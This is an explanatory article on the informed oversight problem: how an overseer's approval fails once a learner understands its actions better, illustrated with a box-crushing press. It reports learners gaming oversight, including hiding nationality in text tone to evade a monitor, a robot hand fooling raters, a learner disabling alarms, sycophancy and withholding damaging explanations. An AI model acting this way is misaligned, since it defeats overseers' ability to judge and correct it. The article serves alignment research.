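# Judging a learner's actions after it acquires concepts the overseer lacks

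## How an overseer trains a learner and falls behind it

In machine learning, an overseer is the person, team or model whose judgements of actions are used to train another model, the learner. Training makes the learner do more of what the overseer approves of. Developers use this arrangement when nobody can write down in advance what a good action is. For example, a program can check who won a game of Go, but not whether a letter is tactful or an economic policy is wise. This relies on the overseer being able to tell good actions from bad ones. But training also makes the learner more capable, and it may eventually understand things about its own actions that the overseer does not. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, have worked on this problem since the 2010s.

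### Training by approval

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to improve a score. It calculates which small change to each one would help, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. In training by approval, the score comes from the overseer's ratings of actions the learner proposes, so gradient descent makes highly rated actions more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples.

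A learner may need thousands of hours of practice, and no person can rate all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network, a reward model, to predict the person's judgement. A person watched two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model gave each clip a total, R₁ or R₂, and the researchers fitted those totals to the person's choices with the formula

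P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When two clips have equal total scores, the person is equally likely to pick either. If one clip leads by 1 point, the person picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88 per cent. The learner practised against the reward model while the person compared new clips, and those comparisons were used to correct the model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

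The person only had to recognise a backflip, not perform or define one. This makes the method convenient, but it also means that the learner receives only a rating, which covers only what the person saw and understood. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the learner would exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Fresh comparisons do not help if the person makes the same mistake every time. Language models that learn from human ratings can become sycophantic because raters tend to like being told what they want to hear.

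### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, had suggested in December 2014 that approval could guide every decision an agent makes. His essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it predicts will bring about some outcome, whether or not anyone would approve of the action.

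His case for Arthur rested largely on how the two kinds of agent fail. A goal-directed agent given a slightly mistaken goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, because correction would stop it from pursuing that goal. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur only does careless work, which Hugh can see and fix. Arthur also doesn't need a refined theory of human values to avoid the worst actions. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano observes that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

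Another argument concerns when the human judges the agent. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) takes it from a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that wants a favourable evaluation at the end of its work can get one by deceiving or brainwashing the evaluator, Hugh. If the agent instead has to satisfy Hugh as he is today, a plan to brainwash him scores badly because he dislikes it. The argument works only if Hugh understands the plan.

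Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two allows. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano hoped to loosen this limit by having Hugh rate many small decisions, giving him extra resources for each rating, and making the overseer more capable step by step as the agent improved.

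Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested a related method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The learner therefore gains from anything that raises the later terms, including tampering. Under MONA, the learner gets credit only for the immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will prove, which the overseer makes without seeing what the action led to.

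In one environment, the learner wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but very easy tests and bad code, and its measured score was high. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back. In a small grid world, a learner with a long planning horizon pushed a block in front of a camera so that it could collect its reward twice, but the MONA learner did not. In a third environment, MONA's benefit disappeared when the researchers based the approval on the outcome of a simulated continuation of the task.

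These environments are small, and the two that used language models had only two steps each. The results still support Christiano's idea that an overseer's foresight can keep a learner away from long schemes the overseer never considered. MONA does not protect against a single action that looks good but is bad. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA learner has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, such as by convincing a human rater that the action will turn out well.

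### Concepts, ontologies and checkpoints

A concept is a distinction that a mind can draw and use to predict and choose. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the machine-learning researcher Been Kim gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment somewhere between liking and love, never romantic, that only grows with time. Someone who has the concept can tell two old neighbours with *jeong* between them from two who are merely polite, and will expect different things of each pair. A visitor without it may watch the same neighbours all day and miss the difference. A definition would help the visitor somewhat, but Kim thinks she would first have to explain a lot about Korean culture to convey the concept. A concept need not have a name. A neural network has a concept if something in its internal activity tracks the distinction and affects what the network does.

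An ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world. A patient describes an illness in terms of pain, fever and tiredness. The doctor uses those concepts too, but also infection, inflammation and blood pressure. Two illnesses that feel identical to the patient may need opposite treatments. The patient can still rate the doctor, but will do so by how the treatment feels.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. The copy stays the same as training continues, so it lacks anything the model learns later. Developers can run a checkpoint just as they run the finished model, so some researchers have considered using an earlier checkpoint to judge a later one.

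### How the learner gets ahead

A neural network learns its concepts through training instead of having them written in by hand. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to raise its score, and a learner usually scores better if it can predict what its actions will lead to. If some feature of a situation separates the actions that work from the ones that fail, a network that uses the feature will score higher than one that doesn't. Training therefore tends to produce a network that uses it, whether or not the developers have noticed the feature or have a word for it.

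DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing network is an early example, which learned Space Invaders from the pixels and the score. The network came to represent screens similarly when their expected future scores were similar, even if they looked different, and to separate screens that looked alike but had different expected scores. No programmer had supplied that grouping. It is much less clear whether the network had anything like a human player's concepts of a ship or a shield.

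In the third MONA environment, the learner had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. The overseer, a monitoring model, read each rewritten text in full and penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner almost never incurred the penalty, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had hidden nationality in the tone of the text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels and changed nothing else, performance collapsed. A person who knows where to look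 can see the difference in tone, so the overseer missed a distinction it could have recognised, though the learner developed this code during training without anyone suggesting it.

Experts can also fail to understand a move they are watching for. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 of the second game, which top players at first took for a blunder. The rules of Go determine who wins, and the players came to see that the move was brilliant. When the overseer's opinion is the only score, a baffling action could be either brilliant or disastrous, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that humans cannot be relied on to tell which.

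An overseer can study the same data as the learner, but has to look for patterns by explicit means, such as reading cases, forming hypotheses and running statistics. The learner found its distinctions through gradient descent, which made an enormous number of small adjustments to its parameters and kept the ones that helped. No one can simply read the combined effect of those adjustments off the parameters. Better records and more time make the overseer more likely to find the same distinctions, but don't guarantee it.

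Sometimes the overseer knows that it doesn't understand what the learner is proposing. Byrnes imagines an AI system that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. He points out that a human supervisor could not evaluate the plan because the words would mean nothing to the supervisor. The supervisor can still withhold approval, but it is worse if the action looks ordinary to the overseer. This would happen if the learner could tell an occupied box from an empty one and the overseer saw only boxes.

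### Amplification and competitiveness

One response is amplification, which means making the overseer more capable as the learner improves by giving it time, tools or many copies of a model to consult. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a repeated procedure called iterated amplification. A human expert H breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model X, and combines the answers. X then learns to produce the combined answer directly. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. Once X can copy H's simple answers, H and several copies of X can answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too, so the team stays modestly ahead of the model it is training. The procedure succeeded on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in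 a network of 64, almost as quickly as direct training on the correct answers. But a short program stood in for H, so the experiments don't show whether people can break up real problems in this way. Byrnes doubts that such methods would work very well.

Any remedy also has to be competitive, meaning that it produces a model about as capable as the unsafe alternative would, at about the same cost. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls a method training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished model can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A method whose overseer rejects everything it cannot follow does badly on performance-competitiveness. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method would make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult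 or impossible to learn, because it keeps the learner from picking up any strategy its overseer cannot understand, whether harmful or excellent.

Developers therefore have a continuing reason to let an overseer approve actions it only partly understands if they look fine or similar actions have worked before. How reliable is the overseer's approval when it lacks a concept needed to tell whether an action is harmful?

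## The man-in-a-box example

A learner operates a press that crushes boxes at a recycling plant, and an overseer rates each action the learner takes. The overseer's ontology contains boxes, weights and flattened cardboard, but no people, so the overseer cannot think of a box as occupied or empty. It approves whenever the learner crushes a box, because that is what the plant does.

At first the learner, like the overseer, knows only about boxes, and the two agree about everything that happens. With more training, the learner begins to distinguish boxes with a man inside from boxes without one. When the next occupied box arrives, the learner moves it to the press and the overseer approves, as before. The action is as deadly as it was earlier in training, but the learner can now predict that a man will die, as could anyone else who has the concept, while the overseer still sees only a box being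 flattened.

The example is useful because readers have the concept the overseer lacks, so they can see the mistake. No real overseer knows about boxes but not people, but people who oversee a model with concepts beyond their own are in the same position as the overseer in the example.

### What the missing concept costs

Suppose that crushing a box is worth +1, that one box in 500 holds a man, and that his death costs 1,000. Crushing an empty box is then worth +1 and crushing an occupied one is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999. An overseer that knows only boxes approves every crushing, for an average of

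(499/500) × 1 + (1/500) × (−999) = −1 per box.

By its own count it is earning +1 per box.

If the overseer has the concept but cannot see inside the boxes, each crushing is worth −1 on average, so it forbids them all and gets 0. That is the right decision at these odds, but if fewer than one box in 1,000 held a man, crushing every box would average more than 0 with the same payoffs. An overseer that can also tell which boxes are occupied approves crushing only the empty ones and averages 0.998.

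| What the overseer can do | Boxes crushed out of 500 | Men killed | Average value per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only boxes | 500 | 1 | −1 |
| Knows that a box may hold a man, but not which | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can tell which boxes hold a man | 499 | 0 | 0.998 |

Having the concept is therefore worth 1 per box, and being able to apply it adds almost 1 more. The overseer that forbids everything is also less competitive. It gives up 499 harmless crushings to prevent one death, while a rival plant whose overseer has only the concept of a box reports 500 crushed boxes and no problems.

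### What the ratings teach the learner

Suppose the overseer that knows only boxes rates crushing a box at 1 and leaving it alone at 0. It gives the same ratings when a box is occupied, and neither rating includes the 1,000. Over 500 boxes, a learner that crushes everything collects 500 points and a learner that spares the man collects 499. When the learner discovers him, the ratings therefore give it a small reason to crush his box and no reason to spare him. A learner might start out reluctant to kill, perhaps because of earlier training on human writing. Training on these ratings would weaken that reluctance, but slowly, since only one box in 500 has a man in it.

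Collecting more ratings does not help. An overseer comparing a clip of the press crushing an occupied box with a clip of it crushing an empty one sees no difference and picks each about half the time. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, this means the two clips have equal reward (R₁ = R₂), so a reward model fitted to a million such comparisons cannot distinguish them either.

Occupied boxes might also score slightly higher. A man adds weight, and the overseer may have a mild preference for heavy boxes. Say it rates the crushing of an occupied box at 1.1. In the same formula, a lead of 0.1 means that the overseer prefers the occupied box in about 52.5 per cent of comparisons, which it might never notice about itself. Let the learner choose between one occupied and one empty box, and let p be the probability that it takes the occupied one. Its expected rating is

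J = 1.1p + 1.0(1 − p).

If a single adjustable number θ determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), then training changes θ in proportion to

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(1.1 − 1.0).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing p towards 1. A smaller bonus would slow the change, and random noise might hide it in a short training run, but any bonus above zero pushes p in the same direction.

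The preference can increase the number of deaths. Suppose boxes arrive ten at a time and the press has room for one. A learner that picks at random kills a man in one crushing out of 500. A learner that prefers occupied boxes finds at least one occupied box in about 2 per cent of batches (1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.0198), so it kills about ten times as often. The true average falls from −1 to about −18.8 per crushing, while the overseer's ratings rise a little.

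The bonus also gives the learner a way to acquire the concept. If occupied and empty boxes always earned the same rating, learning to tell them apart would not improve the learner's rating on this task, and it would have to pick up the distinction from other training. If bodies jammed the press instead, occupied boxes would score lower and the learner would avoid them, but only until someone repaired the press.

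Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which a learner can safely be guided by approval. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y and B(y) the overseer's rating of it. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the learner, which roughly means that the learner cannot predict the overseer's errors, then the learner serves the overseer's real interests by maximising the rating. The condition fails once the learner knows about men, because it can then predict something it could not before: the ratings are 1,000 too high for occupied boxes and correct for empty ones. This happens even though the overseer is no worse at its job. According to Arbital, the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the learner.

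### Four reasons for a mistaken approval

An overseer can approve the fatal crushing because it lacks a fact, lacks a concept, fails to apply a concept it has, or does not know how much the harm matters.

An overseer that is missing a fact knows what a man is but doesn't know that there is one in this box. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a workplace example in which a non-technical chief executive supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite part of the company's login system. It inspects the code and finds a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations finish in a certain order. The rewrite would expose the bug and prevent some users from logging in at busy times. The executive cannot inspect the code, but she understands failed logins, so one sentence from the agent would be enough for her to judge the proposal.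 The agent may also be missing a fact, namely how much she values reliability compared with performance.

The learner may have no incentive to tell the overseer "there is a man in this box." One suggested remedy is to reward the learner for an informative explanation, in addition to the overseer's rating. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this is difficult when a good explanation lowers the rating. If the overseer knows what a man is, being told about the man changes the rating from +1 to −999.

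Sometimes the overseer could get the missing fact from a better view. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by rating flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the raters could not tell the difference. No score computed from what the rater sees can match the true value in such cases, since two identical-looking boxes may be worth +1 and −999 but must get the same score. A second camera would probably have let the raters see what the hand was doing. The paper classes this kind of limited view as a tractable problem, but the possibility of misleading human raters as a fundamental one.

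A second camera would not help an overseer that lacks the concept. The overseer would see a shape inside the box, which it might take for packing material, and it would not understand the sentence about the man. The LessWrong contributor Kaj describes a new concept as an added dimension, so a mind that described things in N dimensions now uses N + 1. Children go through this when they realise that a thing's volume is separate from its height. The learner at the press used to see two boxes of the same size and weight as the same thing, but it can now distinguish them by whether anyone is inside.

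*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for ideas on how to get a model to report its latent knowledge, treats the gap more formally by representing the human's and the model's pictures of the world as two Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. An "ontology mismatch" occurs when the variables in the two nets do not correspond. The man in the box is a mild case, because the overseer's net would need only one or a few more variables. In the hard cases, the model's net can be arbitrarily larger than the human's, and a single human variable can depend on a fixed fraction of the model's net. The model then might not have a single variable that means "man" for a person to find and label.

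An overseer may also have the concept but fail to apply it, because the overseer is tired or the box is an unusual shape. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a person evaluates blocks of computer code that differ in four features. One block has the features (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first 1 stands for a security vulnerability. The evaluator overlooks the vulnerability and judges the block as if it were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the feedback on the four blocks shown fits the true reward and a false one equally well. Adding a fifth block, in which the evaluator does notice the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, provided that whoever interprets the feedback knows how the evaluator misreads the block with the overlooked vulnerability.

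An overseer that has the concept of a man but only sometimes notices one will object when it does, and its objections are evidence that it cares about men in general. An overseer without the concept never objects on those grounds, so even a perfect analysis of its ratings could not reveal a concern for the man.

Occasional lapses also do less harm, at least at first. An overseer that misses one man in ten and approves only the boxes it thinks are empty averages about 0.80 per box, well above the 0 it would get by forbidding everything. That figure assumes the learner has no influence over which men the overseer misses. If occupied boxes score slightly higher when they get past the overseer, training favours a learner that finds out which men the overseer tends to miss and brings it those boxes.

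In the remaining case, the overseer can see what is in the box but does not know how much it matters. Suppose some boxes hold a crab instead of a man, and the harm of a crab's death is an unknown amount c. Crushing every box is then worth an average of 1 − c/500 per box. An overseer that cannot tell which boxes hold crabs should approve every crushing if c is below 500 and none if c is above 500, so it needs a fairly precise answer to a difficult moral question. An overseer that can see the crabs only has to decide whether a crab's life is worth more than one flattened box. Better observation lets the overseer manage with a less precise moral answer, but how existing values should extend to a new concept remains a separate problem.

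### The breakable vase

A participant in an online forum discussion of iterated amplification describes an amplified overseer that does not know vases can break. The overseer has many parts, each handling a piece of the decision. The part that deals with the vase searches a shared database for information, finds nothing and carries on. The vase breaks, and the overseer receives negative feedback. It works out that it would have decided better had the database said that vases are breakable, so it adds that fact. The next time, the same search finds the entry and the overseer is more careful with the vase. The discussion does not settle whether the overseer could trace the accident to the missing entry in a reasonable time, given that each part understands only a little of the original decision.

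The overseer in this story seems to be missing only a fact. It can understand "breakable" once the word is in the database, and it learns from the accident because the damage brings negative feedback. At the press, the overseer that knows only boxes would see a flat, perhaps wet, box and might record a leak. Nobody sends it negative feedback, so it has no reason to look for a missing entry, and it lacks the concept it would need to write one.

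Suppose somebody did send feedback, an unexplained penalty of 1,000 whenever a man died. After enough boxes, the overseer would notice that crushing loses 1 per box on average, and it could stop, which would raise its average from −1 to 0. To reach 0.998, it would still have to find what the penalised boxes have in common, which means acquiring the concept. Several men would also have died in the process, whereas the overseer in the forum example lost a vase.

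### When a partial concept misleads

An overseer with a partial grasp of a concept can make the opposite mistake and judge a harmless action to be harmful. Suppose the overseer learns to recognise men by their shape, and one box in ten holds a shop mannequin. In every 500 boxes, it now forbids crushing the 50 that hold mannequins as well as the one that holds a man, and its average falls from 0.998 to 0.898. An overseer that knows only boxes would judge the mannequin boxes correctly. The one that recognises shapes still does far better overall, because mistaking a mannequin for a man loses 1, while mistaking a man for packing loses 1,000.

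Kaj discusses how the arrival of aircraft affected the idea of owning land. Someone who thinks that owning a field includes owning all the air above it will see every passing plane as trespassing. Kaj guesses that people rejected this view partly because a plane that flies high enough does the landowner no harm. A reply to the essay gives the example of someone who learns from quantum physics that objects don't have definite places, as we ordinarily assume they do. That person might conclude that food is nowhere in particular and that eating is therefore meaningless. According to the reply, this confuses the map with the territory, because physics has changed how we describe eating but people still need to eat.

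Readers can miss this possibility in the man-in-a-box example because they know from the start that the box contains a man and that crushing him is terrible. An overseer that does not understand an objection cannot tell, from the objection alone, whether the objector sees a man or a mannequin.

### Known and unknown harm

Before the learner acquired the concept, men were already dying in the press and nobody at the plant knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes such harm from harm that comes from something the AI system knows. Its example of unknown harm is a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. The cause of the harm is in the environment, not the system. An overseer could still approve the compound after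 learning everything the system knew about it.

Once the learner can distinguish occupied boxes, the information that would change the overseer's verdict is somewhere in the learner's parameters. Informed oversight aims to get that information to the overseer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts reasons as known even when the system cannot explain them, and compares them to the unconscious biases that affect people's decisions. So the learner at the press may know about the man in this sense without being able to report him. If it does not, questioning it or studying its parameters will not reveal him, and somebody will have to open the boxes to find him.

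Training can favour harm that the learner does not know about. Suppose the overseer gives heavy boxes slightly higher ratings, and most of the heavy boxes hold men. A learner that can only measure weight will come to prefer heavy boxes, and will kill far more often than a learner that picks boxes at random. The learner has no concept of a man, so an overseer that knew everything the learner knew would find only a preference for heavy boxes, which the overseer shares.

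## Why an overseer needs to know what the learner knows

Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem in a 2016 post. The learner, an agent A, receives a task x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer, a second agent B, rates the task and output together, and training adjusts A to raise its ratings. The rating stands in for U, the true utility of the output, which nobody can calculate directly. The problem is to design this setup so that A earns the highest ratings by doing what is best according to U.

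An overseer can be much more capable than the learner and still misjudge its actions. Suppose the learner is asked to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer has read far more and writes better, but it cannot search every book ever printed each time it rates a story. The learner knows it copied the story, but the overseer sees only a good story and rates it highly, which trains the learner to copy obscure books. To rate the story correctly, the overseer needs to know that it was copied.

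### When a better-informed overseer is enough

Christiano also asked when oversight is adequate, meaning that the ratings give the learner the right incentive. He answered with a simple Bayesian model, in which both agents hold probabilities and update them on evidence. Let I_A be the learner's evidence and I_B the overseer's, and suppose that I_B contains everything in I_A and perhaps more. The overseer rates each output at the utility it expects:

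B(y) = E[U(y) | I_B].

The learner does not know what extra evidence the overseer has, so it has to predict the rating. Its prediction is

E[B(y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(y) | I_A].

The last step uses the law of iterated expectations. If someone knows everything you know and more, your best guess at their estimate is your own estimate. So the output with the highest expected rating is also the one the learner expects to be most useful.

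In this version of the box-crushing example, the overseer knows what a man is. Crushing a box is again worth +1, with 1,000 subtracted if it holds a man, but now only one box in 5,000 does. The learner hears a thump from a box and puts the chance of a man at 10 per cent, so it expects crushing to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−999) = −99. If the overseer also heard the thump and can open the box, it will rate the crushing at either +1 or −999. The learner expects an average rating of −99 and leaves the box alone. If the overseer heard nothing and cannot open the box, it rates the crushing at 1 − 1,000/5,000 = 0.8, so the learner gets a positive rating for an action it believes to be worth −99.

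The guarantee assumes that the two agents differ only in their evidence. An ideal Bayesian sees every consequence of its evidence at once, but real learners and overseers have to work them out. For example, someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051 knows that number's factors. Someone given only 8,051 has enough information to find the factors but has to search for them, and with a number hundreds of digits long, the search might never finish.

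Once the learner reasons on its own, it can reach conclusions about its action that the overseer has not reached from the same evidence. A concept it learned in training is one such conclusion. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour, published by Alfour's organisation Conjecture, Christiano described giving the supervisor the same data as the planner, so that actions the planner knows to be bad should get a low reward. Sharing the data makes this more likely, but the supervisor still has to learn the same things from it as the planner does.

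### A learner that defends a network

In 2019 Christiano restated the problem using the example of a learner that protects a computer network. The owner wants to be safe from attack and gives the learner a high rating when there seems to have been no attack. Suppose attackers would break in ten times a month if nothing were done. The learner can close security holes, which leaves two break-ins, both of which set off an alarm. It can also change the alarm settings so that all ten break-ins go unnoticed. If each alarm lowers the rating by one point, the learner scores −2 for closing the holes and 0 for disabling the alarms. Training favours the action with the higher rating, so it favours disabling the alarms. Christiano notes that a learner told to acquire resources could likewise merely convince its owner that the resources exist.

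Watching the learner more closely is not enough. The owner could observe every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing from it. The message that disables the alarms may look like thousands of harmless messages that change a setting. To penalise it, the overseer has to understand what the message will do, and a small gap in that understanding can hide an attack as effectively as a missing camera.

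The overseer needs to know the facts that the learner's choice depends on, but not what each of the learner's parameters does. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running the regression is much easier than working out the line by hand, but the fitted line probably doesn't contain any knowledge that the person who ran it lacks.

### Ascription universality

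In 2019, Christiano used a standard he calls ascription universality to define how well informed the overseer has to be. An overseer is universal with respect to some set of programs if we would adopt the overseer's beliefs whatever we heard about the beliefs of those programs.

For example, suppose the overseer puts the chance that a box holds a man at 1 per cent, and we then find out that the learner puts it at 90 per cent. If the overseer is universal with respect to the learner, we should stay at 1 per cent, because we expect the overseer to have already allowed for anything the learner noticed. If the news would move us towards 90 per cent, the overseer falls short of the standard. In symbols, for any quantity X that we might ask about,

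E[X | the overseer's estimate is p, the learner's estimate is q] = p.

Christiano bases the standard on whom we would trust because a program can be right by luck. For example, computer scientists do not know whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If one program simply answers yes and another simply answers no, one of them is correct. An overseer should not have to match the correct program, since it has no good reason for its answer.

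We use the word "ascription" to include learners that would not report what they believe. We can ascribe beliefs to a learner by asking it questions or by studying its code and memory. The overseer has to do at least as well as the learner under any reasonable method of ascription. A method is unreasonable if the hard part of finding the answer happens in the method rather than in the learner. For example, a program that answers yes to every question will answer yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing the theorem.

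The argument that this standard produces good incentives assumes that the overseer rates every action at the utility it expects and that the learner always takes the action with the higher rating. If the learner takes action y₁ instead of y₂, the overseer must expect y₁ to be at least as good. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the learner's and our own, so we should expect the same. The argument no longer depends on who has which evidence, so it also applies to what the learner worked out for itself.

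It does not say how to build such an overseer. No overseer could think of everything that any program might know, so in a more practical version the overseer has to surpass only the learner it is judging and may study that learner for hints.

The argument also covers only what the learner knows while the overseer is watching. A learner could behave well until somebody factors a certain very large number and then turn harmful. It might not know during training that it would do this, so an overseer that knew everything the learner knew could miss it. Hubinger raised a related concern that the search for a harmful strategy might happen during training and leave only its results in the parameters, like a table of answers. Nobody would attribute a belief to the table, so the overseer may have to surpass the whole training process, not just the finished learner.

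It can also be unclear what counts as knowledge. If the learner predicted what the press will do by simulating every atom in the box, the simulation would include the man's death, but the learner might never represent him as a man. Because the standard depends on whom we would trust, an overseer that convinces us with bad arguments could also meet it.

### Could the overseer manage without this knowledge?

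In an online discussion, a reader asked Christiano why the overseer needs to know so much and suggested several simpler rules. The first was to give a low rating to any action whose rationale the overseer cannot understand. The learner would then be limited to what the overseer understands, but amplification could raise that limit later.

Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thinks such patterns may be important to how people behave intelligently. The overseer might need a lot of amplification before it understood why an action X works. By then the learner would also be more capable and would have found a more sophisticated action Y that the overseer could not understand, so the overseer would keep rejecting the learner's best ideas.

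He also doubted that an overseer could apply the rule. Any action has many consequences, and the overseer understands only some of them, so actions do not divide neatly into understood and not understood. The overseer at the press that knows only boxes would say it understands crushing a box perfectly well, so a rule against actions it doesn't understand would not save the man.

The reader then suggested that the learner explain each action. An explanation helps when the action is good and the overseer only needs to be shown why, but when the action is bad, the overseer needs to hear the case against it, which the learner may have no incentive to provide. Saunders identified the same problem with rewarding explanations for being informative. A second AI system could argue against the action, as in debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Christiano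 considers it an open question whether debate works. He also notes that a learner's knowledge can come from complicated patterns in its training data, which a hint may not be enough to convey to the overseer.

Another participant described an agent that has a harmful goal and searches for plans that serve it, look good to the overseer and have an ordinary explanation. Lobbyists do something like this to politicians, and spies do it to counterintelligence officers. The reader expected further training to remove such an agent, because a similar agent that cared more about looking good and less about the harmful goal would get higher ratings. That is true in theory, but reinforcement learning does not always find the agent with the highest ratings, so the harmful one might survive. The reader also worried about an agent that only wants to look good, because with enough training it would probably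 find flaws in how the overseer judges actions.

The next suggestion was that the overseer should ask itself, "If I had thought of this action, how much would I approve of it?" It would sometimes approve an action with bad consequences it had not foreseen, but it would also make such mistakes if it made every decision itself. Christiano answered that an overseer who comes up with a sophisticated plan usually knows why the plan works, but does not know this when the plan comes from a learner. He allowed that the overseer might also find a plan without this knowledge, either by luck or by running a very powerful search, but he considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason as powerful learners.

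A learner in training may try far more actions than a person would, so it is more likely to find one that fools an imperfect detector. The reader fairly objected that people also often do things simply because they worked before. A network administrator with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and start using it everywhere. But if one action in 10,000 fools the detector, an administrator who tries 20 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one, while a training run that tries a million will find about 100 and then make them more common.

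The reader also asked whether the problem would disappear if the learner imitated the overseer instead of trying to earn high ratings. Christiano agreed that setting the right objective for an imitator would not require informed oversight. But someone would still have to check that the imitator had not developed sophisticated reasoning of its own that could lead it to behave differently in a new situation. He also did not see how imitation could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning adds nothing.

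### Refusing good ideas or rewarding hidden harm

The reader's remaining suggestion was to judge actions by their results. If action X keeps turning out well, the overseer can see this and approve X without knowing why it works. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem. The learner may know that the outcome was bad even though it looked good, such as when no alarm sounds because the learner disabled it.

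Waiting for results is also impractical when they take a long time. Christiano gives the example of an agent that helps advance basic science, which may one day improve cancer treatment. The overseer can't wait 40 years to rate each action during training. It can observe the short-term results, but it has to predict the rest, so its ratings can be only as good as its predictions.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano describes an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that the people in charge cannot follow. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they do not understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently rule out many things the system could do for them.

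MONA, a training method that gives the learner no credit for later results, is close to refusing plans the overseer does not understand. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind said that if the overseer does not understand how a plan would exploit the reward, training will not by default encourage the plan. The same applies to excellent plans that the overseer does not understand, like AlphaGo's move 37.

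An overseer could try to reject actions it does not understand unless they resemble past successes. Christiano thinks overseers need to rely on this resemblance to stay competitive. But the learner can then benefit from actions that only look like past successes, even if the overseer rates every action before seeing its results. An overseer that knew what the learner knew could approve the good accelerator design and reject the bad one.

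An informed overseer would probably be more expensive to run than the learner. Christiano thinks this is acceptable if the overseer gives few enough ratings. An overseer that costs ten times as much as the learner should rate fewer than one action in ten. If it rated one in 50, it would add 20 per cent to the cost of running the learner. That increase would be worth accepting if the alternative were to give up reinforcement learning, but the learner might not do as well with so few ratings.

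### Can an overseer find its own blind spots?

It would help if the overseer could at least tell when it was missing something. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an agent cannot discover a blind spot by examining, one at a time, the things it confuses. He represents what an agent can perceive as a partition of all possible inputs into groups called cells. The agent cannot tell apart two inputs in the same cell. For the overseer that knows only boxes, an occupied box and an empty box of the same size and weight are in the same cell.

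Let P(s) be what an agent perceives when it receives the input s. Mahran assumes that the agent's behavior depends on the input only through P(s). If P(s₁) = P(s₂), then anything the agent works out from its perception must be the same for both inputs, including its ratings and its answer to the question "Am I missing anything about this box?" An overseer that perceives the box the same way whether or not there is a man inside will therefore give the same answer in both cases.

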